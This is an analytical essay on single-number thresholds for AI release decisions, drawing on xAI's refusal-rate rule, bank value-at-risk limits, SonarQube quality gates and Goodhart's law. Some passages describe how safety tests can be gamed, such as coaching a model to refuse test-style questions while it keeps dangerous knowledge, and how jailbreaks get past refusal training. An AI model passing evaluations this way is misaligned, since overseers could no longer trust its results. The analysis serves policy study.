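# Whether single-number risk thresholds can govern AI deployment decisions

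## What a single-number threshold is in AI policy, banking and software

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action when a measured quantity crosses it. Organisations that repeatedly make risky decisions often rely on one. A government may apply extra rules to every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A bank may cap the loss that one group of traders can risk in a day, and a software company may refuse to ship a program whose code needs too much repair. In each case, comparing two numbers replaces some of the human judgement that the decision would otherwise require.

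A threshold has four parts. The *construct* is the thing people care about, such as how dangerous a model is. The term comes from psychological testing. In that field, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), it means an attribute that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. The *measurement* is the procedure that produces a number to stand for the construct. The *cut-off* is the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable, and the *action* is what somebody has to do when the number is on the unacceptable side.

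In December 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, included a single-number threshold in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025). xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal test of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry. It would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The construct is the help a released model would give someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The measurement is the share of restricted questions the model answers, the cut-off is 5%, and the action is to hold the model back. On a test with 200 restricted questions, a model that answered nine would pass and a model that answered ten would fail.

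On a trading desk the number is often *value at risk* (VaR), the loss a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. If a desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99%, the bank expects it to lose no more than $10 million on 99 trading days out of 100. VaR does not limit how large the loss could be on the remaining day. Suppose the bank sets a cut-off of $12 million for this desk's VaR. The construct is the damage the desk's positions could do to the bank, and the measurement is the output of the bank's statistical model. The action might be an order to sell, or only a call to a risk manager.

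Software teams can build a threshold into their tools. SonarQube, a widely used program from SonarSource, scans source code for problems and lets a team define a "quality gate", a set of conditions the code must meet. According to SonarSource's *Understanding quality gates*, each condition combines a metric, a comparison operator and an error value. A team could set the gate to fail whenever the estimated cost of repairing the code exceeds 5% of the estimated cost of writing it, and have a failed gate stop the release automatically. The default gate is stricter in one respect, since it allows no new issues. The metric is the measurement, and the operator and error value form the cut-off. The team chooses the action when it connects the gate to its release process. The settings don't include the construct, which is how hard the code will be to maintain.

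### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Thresholds in AI policy differ mainly in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes computing power as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk.

A *compute threshold* is a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can measure this number easily and forecast it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. It is loosely connected to danger, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that better algorithms may produce a high-risk model with less compute than expected, while a very large model may have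 only benign capabilities. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

A *capability threshold* is a threshold on what a model can do, described in words or measured by a test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capabilities are more directly linked to harm than compute is, but measuring them requires an existing model and a test that detects the right skill. Harm also depends on things outside the model. Koessler and colleagues mention how many malicious people might use it, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

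A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For AI, it might be a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues collect several such rules from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those values, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

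A risk threshold limits risk directly rather than through a proxy, which makes it the most principled of the three but also the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators have long records of accidents and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, whereas AI developers have little data on past harm and may face new kinds of failure. OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion connected with the AI Action Summit, in which participants said that general-purpose systems have too many possible uses for their risks to be estimated easily. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

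Moving from compute towards risk makes a threshold somewhat more clearly relevant to the decision, but also makes the number harder to estimate reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

xAI's 1 in 20 does not fit neatly anywhere on the chain. It tests a *safeguard*, which is a measure that lowers the harm a model can do, such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted access. A model might know a great deal about nerve agents and still pass, provided it declines to talk about them. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in 2024, leave room for this: a company may define its thresholds by safeguards or by the setting in which it deploys a model, as well as by capabilities or estimates of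 risk.

### How a bank's risk appetite becomes limits

Banks set their numbers from the top down. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, defines the usual terms in its guidance *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). *Risk capacity* is the most risk a bank can bear with its present resources before breaking regulators' capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. *Risk appetite* is the kinds and total amount of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. A *risk limit* is a number that applies the appetite to one desk, portfolio or type of risk.

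The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draw up the appetite statement with the board of directors, which approves it. The three executives then translate it into limits for each part of the business. They can't simply divide up the total, because two desks that hold the same bonds will lose money on the same day. The Financial Stability Board therefore wants banks to consider how risks interact and to run stress tests on the whole institution as well as on its parts. It also warns against simply copying competitors' limits or relying on the regulator's. Some risks, such as damage to a bank's reputation, are hard to put into figures, so the appetite statement has to cover them in words.

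When a desk breaches its limit, the head of the business line must act in time to manage the exposure and promptly report the breach to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the board about any material breach that could push the whole bank past its risk appetite. The chief executive keeps a policy for notifying the board and the bank's supervisor of serious breaches. The board discusses the breach and makes sure that "appropriate action" follows. Internal auditors check whether staff are identifying and reporting breaches properly.

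The principles do not specify what that action should be. Traders must stay within their limits, but a bank may raise the limit of one business line, with approval from senior management and, where appropriate, the board, as long as total risk stays within the bank's appetite. It could make room by cutting risk elsewhere or by transferring an unused part of another business line's limit.

Banks and AI developers also differ in whose losses they count. A bank sets its limits mainly to keep itself solvent, although its depositors benefit too. The AI thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss concern harm to the public, not the developer's own financial and legal risks. A bank that ignores a sound limit may well lose money itself, but if an AI developer ignores one, most of the harm may fall on other people.

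### Technical debt, from metaphor to ratio

*Technical debt* is the extra work that shortcuts in software code create later. The idea comes from Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on building software for managers of short-term securities. Cunningham compared shipping first-draft code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they don't, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt", and the interest can eventually bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill. The report gives no method for measuring the debt or its interest. Later writers applied the term to much more than first drafts, and *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces such debt to the tension between good engineering practice and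 other pressures on a project.

The technical debt metaphor became a quantity when tools began to estimate repair time. SonarSource co-founder Freddy Mallet, in *SQALE, the ultimate Quality Model to assess Technical Debt*, presents this as a way to explain the health of code to people who do not write it. Lenarduzzi, Martini and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Towards Surgically-Precise Technical Debt Estimation*. SonarQube checks the code against a list of coding rules and estimates the time needed to repair each violation. The technical debt is the sum of the repair times for maintainability problems.

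A large program will have more debt than a small one, so the tool also reports a ratio:

technical debt ratio = estimated repair time ÷ (assumed time to write one line × number of lines)

The assumed time is 30 minutes a line unless the user changes it. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* gives the example of a program of 63,987 lines with 122,563 minutes of debt, about 255 eight-hour days, which makes the ratio 6.4%. On the default scale, a program gets an A for maintainability up to 5% and a B from there to 10%, so this one gets a B. The ratio includes only the time needed to fix the bad code, not Cunningham's interest, which is the time programmers lose while that code stays in place.

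### Validity, reliability, miscalibration and gaming

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept, or construct, it is meant to measure and not something else. It is a constant question for AI tests because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains, they measure abstract constructs indirectly and no definite metric exists for those constructs. Evidence for validity can take several forms, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025). For instance, scores should predict performance in real settings, and they should correlate with scores on tests of similar things but not with scores on tests of different things. xAI's rule raises a doubt about validity. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which critiques an earlier version of the framework containing the same figure, objects that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 applies with or without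 jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its refusal training. Without jailbreaks, the test measures how the model responds to people who ask plainly, but a determined weapon-maker would try jailbreaks too.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. One common form, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) discusses alongside construct validity, is agreement between the people or programs that do the scoring. For example, two graders might read the same 200 replies to restricted questions. One counts vague, half-useful replies as answers and finds 12 (6%), while the other does not and finds 8 (4%). If the threshold lies between those rates, the same model fails with the first grader and passes with the second. Good agreement would not make the test valid, however. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the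 same score every time while missing part of its construct.

*Miscalibration* means that the threshold is set at a value that does not match the level of risk it is meant to mark, even though the measurement may be sound. Koessler and colleagues describe one way this could happen to capability thresholds. A company that asks only whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and ignores how likely that is, may set the cut-off too low and restrict models that pose little risk because malicious people cannot get access to them or because society has built up its defences. The cut-off could equally be too high and let too much through.

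*Gaming* means improving the measured number without improving what it stands for. SonarSource's example program moves from a B to an A if somebody raises the assumed time to write a line from 30 minutes to 40, which lowers the ratio from 6.4% to 4.8% with no change to the code. A team may have an honest reason for the change, such as programmers who really are that slow, but an outsider who sees only the grade cannot tell whether it does. Gaming need not be deliberate. One concern in an Oxford expert survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), is that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold.

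### Three roles for a number

Two organisations can use the same measurement and the same cut-off and still give the number very different amounts of power.

A single-number threshold can be a *bright line*, meaning that once the number crosses it, a set action follows and nobody has discretion to do otherwise. xAI's December 2025 rule reads like a bright line, and so does a quality gate that automatically stops a release.

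A number may *trigger a review* whose outcome is open. Breaches of bank limits mostly work this way under the Financial Stability Board's principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a graded version at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which scores a model's risk from 1 to 5. At the two lowest scores, the engineering team only documents its test results. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader, and at 5 an independent committee has to approve the assessment.

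A number may also *inform a judgement*, as one piece of evidence among others. Koessler and colleagues want AI risk estimates to be used this way for now, because the estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict rule. xAI has moved in the same direction. Its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) no longer contains the 1-in-20 figure, and the final decision on a model reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

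Changing a threshold's role can be as easy as changing a setting. In SonarQube, a failed quality gate can block new code from being merged or just send an email to subscribers. The choice affects how accurate the number has to be. If the threshold determines the decision, a measurement error near the cut-off leads to a wrong decision. If it triggers a review, a reading that is too high creates a few days of work for reviewers, who can correct it. A reading that is too low is more serious because the review never starts.

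## When theory favours a fixed number over case-by-case judgement

Decision theory offers a simple way to work out where a threshold should sit. Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model that may be dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs society C1. Holding back a safe one costs C2, mostly in benefits that people have to do without. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of p × C1, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C2. Holding back is the cheaper choice when

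p × C1 > (1 − p) × C2

which is the same as

p > C2 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If the loss from releasing an unsafe model (C1) is 99 and the loss from holding back a safe one (C2) is 1, the cut-off is a 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, chance that the model is unsafe. A developer who is 98% sure that a model is safe should still hold it back, because the expected loss is 1.98 (0.02 × 99) from releasing it and 0.98 (0.98 × 1) from holding it back.

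The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two losses, but it is very sensitive to that ratio. Someone who thinks the harm would be 990 rather than 99 will want a cut-off of about 0.1%. People who disagree tenfold about how bad a disaster would be will therefore want cut-offs that differ roughly tenfold, even if they agree completely about the model.

### Why the right cut-off moves

The costs also change from one release to the next. The figures below are invented, but they show how far the cut-off can travel.

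| Release | C1 (harm if dangerous) | C2 (benefits lost if safe) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone, weak safeguards | 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Same model, safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm | 9.9 | 1 | 9.2% |
| A more useful model, weak safeguards | 99 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Access for vetted researchers only | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2.0% |

Restricting access prevents as much harm here as the safeguards do, but it also removes most of the benefits, so the cut-off barely rises.

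If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the developer should release it when safeguards are strong and hold it back when they are weak. A threshold fixed at 1% would wrongly block release in the first case, with an expected loss of about 0.5, and one fixed at 9.2% would wrongly allow it in the second, with an expected loss of 4. No single threshold gets both cases right, but when the losses are this unequal, one that is too strict does less damage than one that is too lax.

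Regulators in older industries have not settled on one value either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Few regulators seem to have derived their limits from costs and benefits, and most appear to have copied them from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit, measured by company revenue, society expects in return for the risk of one death, and applied the result to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

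### What a developer gains by fixing the number anyway

The case for a fixed number depends on who would otherwise work out the cut-off for each release, when they would do it, and whether anyone else could check their work. If the right cut-off keeps changing, recalculating it for every release is the obvious alternative.

Legal scholars have long discussed this choice as one between rules and standards. "Do not release a model that answers 5% of these questions" is a rule, whereas "Do not release an unreasonably dangerous model" is a standard. Nobody knows exactly what the standard requires until a court or regulator applies it to something a developer has already done. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicators who judge them afterwards.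 People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do.

The effort of writing a rule is easier to justify when people will use the rule often. A software team may run its quality gate many times a day, and a bank checks its VaR limits daily. The case is weaker for frontier AI, where Koessler and colleagues think much of the risk could come from a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a particular model. Considering effort alone, a careful one-off judgement might well make more sense for those decisions than a rule.

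Kaplow also distinguishes whether a law gets its content before or after people act from how detailed the law is. A developer could commit in advance to the whole table above, with different cut-offs for different safeguards and kinds of access. That would answer much of the objection that one value cannot fit every release, without leaving the decision to launch week. However, the rule would be longer and leave more room to argue about which row applies.

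Committing to a threshold in advance matters because the people who make release decisions have a stake in the outcome. Suppose a developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from releasing a dangerous model but the full loss from holding back a safe one. If society's cut-off is 1%, the developer's own cut-off is 1 ÷ (9.9 + 1), or 9.2%. Even if it believes every figure in its calculation, it can release models that it should have held back. The incentive to release grows close to launch, when staff have finished the product and a competitor may be about to ship a similar one. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A threshold fixed beforehand removes that particular excuse. It also ties the estimate to a decision, so that a worrying result is not simply filed away.

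A fixed threshold works as a commitment only if changing it is harder than changing one's mind. The commitment is weak if a company can publish a new policy whenever it likes, which is how xAI removed its 1-in-20 figure. A law or a contract with an outside party would bind the company more strongly.

A known number also lets engineers plan for it and helps customers and investors guess what will happen next. Outsiders may be able to check compliance without repeating the whole decision, although how easily depends on what the threshold measures. Checking a compute threshold mostly means counting operations. Koessler and colleagues warn that checking a risk threshold requires a case-by-case review of the company's estimates, and regulators may have to produce their own. A risk threshold therefore loses much of the easy verification that makes rules attractive.

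The remaining argument concerns rival developers, who might all prefer to hold back a certain kind of model if the others do too. To do so, they need to agree on where to stop and be able to see whether the others have stopped. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can coordinate on an option simply because it stands out. When asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, many of his respondents chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Schelling applied the same idea to limits in war. Two enemies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas, but an agreement to use only some would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

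A round number can serve AI developers as such a *focal point* even if nobody can show that it is better than slightly higher or lower numbers. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies judge their own contribution to risk against what they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A shared threshold that applies whatever competitors do would prevent this.

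### Why Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions

These arguments support fixing some number, but they don't establish what it should measure. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds. To set a capability threshold, a team would map the ways a model could cause harm and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

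They use the risk threshold only indirectly in the decision because risk estimates are so unreliable. Past incidents are scarce, and relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold intelligence about malicious groups and weak points in society. Capability test results are much less uncertain.

A strict risk threshold would also shift motivated reasoning to the risk estimate. A company that can no longer argue about how much risk is acceptable has more reason to produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow it. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting the estimate into parts. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with producing, formulating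 and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily bias the overall estimate.

For now, they would have a crossed risk threshold trigger something milder than an automatic refusal, such as further tests or notifying the board or a regulator, who might have a veto. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its own risk estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible if the company is honest about its reasons, but it weakens the commitment because a company that simply wanted to release the model could give the same reasons.

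### Goodhart's law

Another problem with a fixed number is that people start optimising for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

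In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe several mechanisms behind the law. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and allows anything that scores above a cut-off on the proxy.

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the option with the best score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Safety tests can have the same problem. Suppose a safeguard's true failure rate is 6%, meaning it lets a model answer 6% of restricted questions, which is too many under a 1-in-20 rule. On a test of 200 randomly drawn questions, it will pass by luck about 23% of the time. If a developer tries five equally bad safeguards, each on a fresh set of questions,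 the chance that at least one passes is about 74%, even if nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but a regulator who knows how many versions the developer tried can correct for it.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people learned how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Damage estimates based on those readings would be wrong for the most severe storms. A compute threshold can fail in the same way, because it relies on a relationship between compute and capability observed in models trained in the usual ways, and a developer trying to stay below the threshold has a strong incentive to look for unusual ones.

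In *causal* Goodhart, somebody acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing them, but the students learn nothing from this. A less blatant example is training a model to refuse questions in the style of a particular test. The test score improves, but the model still contains the knowledge, and a person who phrases the request differently may get it.

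*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it. They also retell the story, possibly untrue, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Developers facing a release threshold, traders facing a VaR limit and programmers facing a quality gate can all have a similar incentive to meet the measure without serving its purpose. They can also deliberately use any of the other three mechanisms.

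How much harm follows depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, so that very large ones are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is weak. Higher scores still go with better outcomes on average, but the improvement is smaller than it appears. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, Goodhart's law is strong. Among the highest scores, a higher score then goes with a worse outcome, so choosing the very best score gives a worse result than choosing a merely good one.

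Luck on a 200-question test produces mild errors, but deliberate manipulation may not, because the manipulator chooses how large the error will be.

### Danielsson's argument about bank risk models

Danielsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, develops this worry for banking by adding a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." The argument has two parts, which have different implications for AI.

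VaR at 99% marks a single point in the range of possible losses, so a bank can manipulate it by moving losses beyond that point. Danielsson (2000), in an earlier version of *The Emperor has no Clothes*, shows how a bank could do this with options. Suppose a desk loses $15 million on 2% of days and nothing on the others. Its 99% VaR is $15 million, which breaches a limit of $12 million. The desk then rearranges its trades so that it loses $80 million on 0.5% of days and nothing on the others. Its average daily loss has risen from $300,000 to $400,000, and its worst day is more than five times as bad. But its 99% VaR is now zero, because the chance of losing anything on a given day is below 1%. A measure that averages the losses beyond the 99% point would have risen.

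The other part can happen without bad faith. Danielsson observes that a bank that acts on a risk forecast changes the market it was forecasting, whereas a meteorologist can forecast the weather without changing it. Before the Russian crisis of 1998, most financial institutions used similar models and often similar limits. Each limit may have looked sensible on its own, but when prices began to swing, many institutions breached theirs together and sold the same volatile assets. The selling pushed prices further and made buyers harder to find.

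A shared threshold helps when the danger comes from rivals racing each other, because it gives them a common place to stop, but it can do harm when the danger comes from everyone reacting in the same way at once. AI release thresholds look more like the racing case, since one company's decision to hold a model back does not make another company's model more dangerous.

Danielsson's corollary is also broader than the evidence for it. Portfolio insurance, a trading strategy that many investors followed at once, worsened the 1987 crash, but Danielsson acknowledges that regulation played no direct role in it. In the 2000 version, he writes that it is unknown whether regulation escalates crises by making banks act alike, and he accepts that risk models are reliable in stable periods. The history supports the narrower claim that a model estimated in calm times can fail when many people act on it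 together in a crisis. The manipulation argument applies more directly to AI thresholds.

### When gaming outweighs commitment

Whether somebody will game a threshold is partly a matter of price. Let V be what a developer gains by passing, k the cost of gaming the test, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. Gaming pays when

V > k + q × F

If a release is worth $500 million, gaming costs $5 million and inspectors catch one offender in ten, any penalty below about $5 billion leaves gaming profitable. Banks that use their own risk models face a similar calculation. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) worked out which combinations of capital requirements and penalties would make banks report their risk truthfully, and found that actual penalties fail to deter misreporting.

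Better measures can also attract more gaming. Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, consider lenders who score borrowers on something the borrowers can alter at a cost. If that input predicted default in the old, unmanipulated data, using it in a scoring model changes the relationship and makes the old estimates outdated. If it never predicted default, the estimates stay stable. Goodhart's law thus threatens the informative measures, which are the ones a regulator would want to use.

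A threshold can still be worth having despite some gaming. Imagine 100 release decisions, five of them about dangerous models, with the original losses of 99 for releasing a dangerous model and 1 for holding back a safe one. Developers judging case by case release two dangerous models and hold back five safe ones, for a total loss of 203. A threshold lets one dangerous model through and holds back 20 safe ones, for a total loss of 119. But if gaming gets one more dangerous model past the threshold, its total loss rises to 218, making it worse than case-by-case judgement.

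The stakes matter as well. If a dangerous release counts as a loss of only 9, judgement produces a loss of 23 and the threshold produces a loss of 29, even when nobody games it. A fixed threshold therefore makes most sense where a wrong release is far worse than a wrong refusal and faking a pass is difficult or easily detected. It makes least sense where the test is public, coaching a model to pass is easy, and a pass ends all further scrutiny. The last condition is the easiest to change. If exceeding the threshold always blocks a release but staying below it does not guarantee approval, a developer who games the number still has to get past a reviewer.

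### Simple rules under deep uncertainty

The cost formula assumes that somebody can estimate p, but often nobody can. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech about financial regulation, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that a decision-maker with so little to go on should use a simple rule instead of weighing every piece of evidence. A dog catches a frisbee without solving any equations, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros think regulators could learn from this, since international agreements on bank capital grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 pages in 2004.

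Their main argument is that a complicated model is more likely to mistake noise for a pattern, because it has more quantities to estimate from the same data. In one experiment they generated artificial share returns from a known formula and had models of varying complexity forecast how much the returns would fluctuate. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model did better than one with exactly the right form. The model with the right form needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to beat a much simpler one. They cite a similar result for investors, in which splitting money equally among all the available assets beat a sophisticated method of weighting them unless the investor had more than 3,000 months of data. Their comparison of simple and complex measures on real banks also supports this argument.

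AI developers have far less data on catastrophes than banks have on share prices, so the argument gives them good reason not to base a release decision on an elaborate estimate of risk, as Koessler and colleagues also conclude. It is less useful for choosing a simple rule. The dog's rule works because gaze angle guides it to the frisbee and because dogs can practise. Haldane and Madouros admit that someone with experience has to pick the right simple rule. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes, so a developer could choose a simple number that has little to do with the danger.

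People also disagree about whether simple rules are harder to evade. Supporters consider them "tougher to game", as Kwak (2012) reports in a commentary on the debate. A rule with thousands of adjustable parts gives a bank more to manipulate. But a bank can also exploit a simple rule by changing what the rule doesn't measure. The *leverage ratio*, which divides a bank's own capital by its total assets, counts a government bond and a speculative loan the same way. A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4% whichever it holds. If the limit stops the bank from growing, it can sell the bonds and make riskier loans. Haldane and Madouros themselves concede this, calling it "a classic Goodhart's Law".

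They propose putting the leverage ratio on a more equal footing with a *risk-weighted ratio*, which counts riskier assets more heavily. Suppose the bank starts with $50 of bonds weighted at zero and $50 of loans weighted at 100%. Its $4 of capital is 8% of its $50 of risk-weighted assets. If it swaps the bonds for loans, the leverage ratio stays at 4%, but the risk-weighted ratio falls from 8% to 4%, reflecting the added risk. If the bank instead persuades its regulator to give the loans a lower weight, the risk-weighted ratio rises but the leverage ratio stays the same.

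Compute and capability thresholds could similarly make up for each other's weaknesses. More efficient training can keep a developer below a compute threshold, but it won't lower the model's score on a capability test. Training a model to fail the capability test doesn't reduce the amount of compute used. Haldane and Madouros would still want supervisors to use judgement alongside the two numbers. They wanted a shorter rulebook partly to give a smaller group of much more experienced supervisors more room to do so.

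## What numbers AI safety policies and laws contain

AI companies have mostly written their thresholds in words. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine policies contain capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Eight companies have both: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Magic has only the thresholds, and Naver has only the conditions. METR recorded whether each element was present, so a vague promise counts as much as a strict one. It noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

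### Thresholds that people have to interpret

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, divides most risks into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses nearly the same wording for its "High" threshold. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches this level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August.

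Somebody has to decide how much assistance is meaningful and how much risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI uses numbers to trigger a review or inform a judgement, but none of them decides the outcome alone. Before a release, it runs automated tests and compares the scores with preset levels that indicate the model may have reached a new tier. The tier descriptions don't include those levels. A low score can help rule out a tier. After a high score, staff look at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The result is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

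OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks, which it calls "measurable thresholds", also need interpreting. A model can reach the top tier by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two evaluators could watch the same model break into six systems and disagree about whether six is many and whether the systems were hardened.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of the company's framework in September 2025, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. In the September version, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size,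 but the definition of the level includes no figure for it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold concerns new kinds of weapons, and its footnotes give rough magnitudes. The team using the model might have millions of dollars, and without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

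Anthropic's most numerical threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings what previously took two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

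The doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused much of it, rather than more staff or chips, so two people could agree that progress had doubled but disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and *responsible scaling officer*, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In a February note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

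Microsoft argues, in a passage that METR quotes, that qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while the science of assessing AI risk is young. This is a fair argument, because a precise cut-off may be in the wrong place if nobody knows which test score corresponds to a dangerous model. But flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to show that it broke its commitments.

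### xAI's two numbers

xAI's December 2025 framework went furthest in the other direction. Besides the limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, xAI set a second condition for deployment: a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. This is a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when something in the prompt puts pressure on it to lie.

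xAI gives no reason for 1 in 20 where it states the rule, and the value is hard to justify from the outside because it applies to single questions. An attacker can ask more than once. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each refusal is independent of the others, someone who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 90 questions the chance is 99%. Real refusals are not independent, and a system that blocked suspicious users after a few attempts would do better than this. On the other hand, one answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with dozens of steps. Whether 5% is strict or lax depends on all of this, even before allowing for sampling error in the test.

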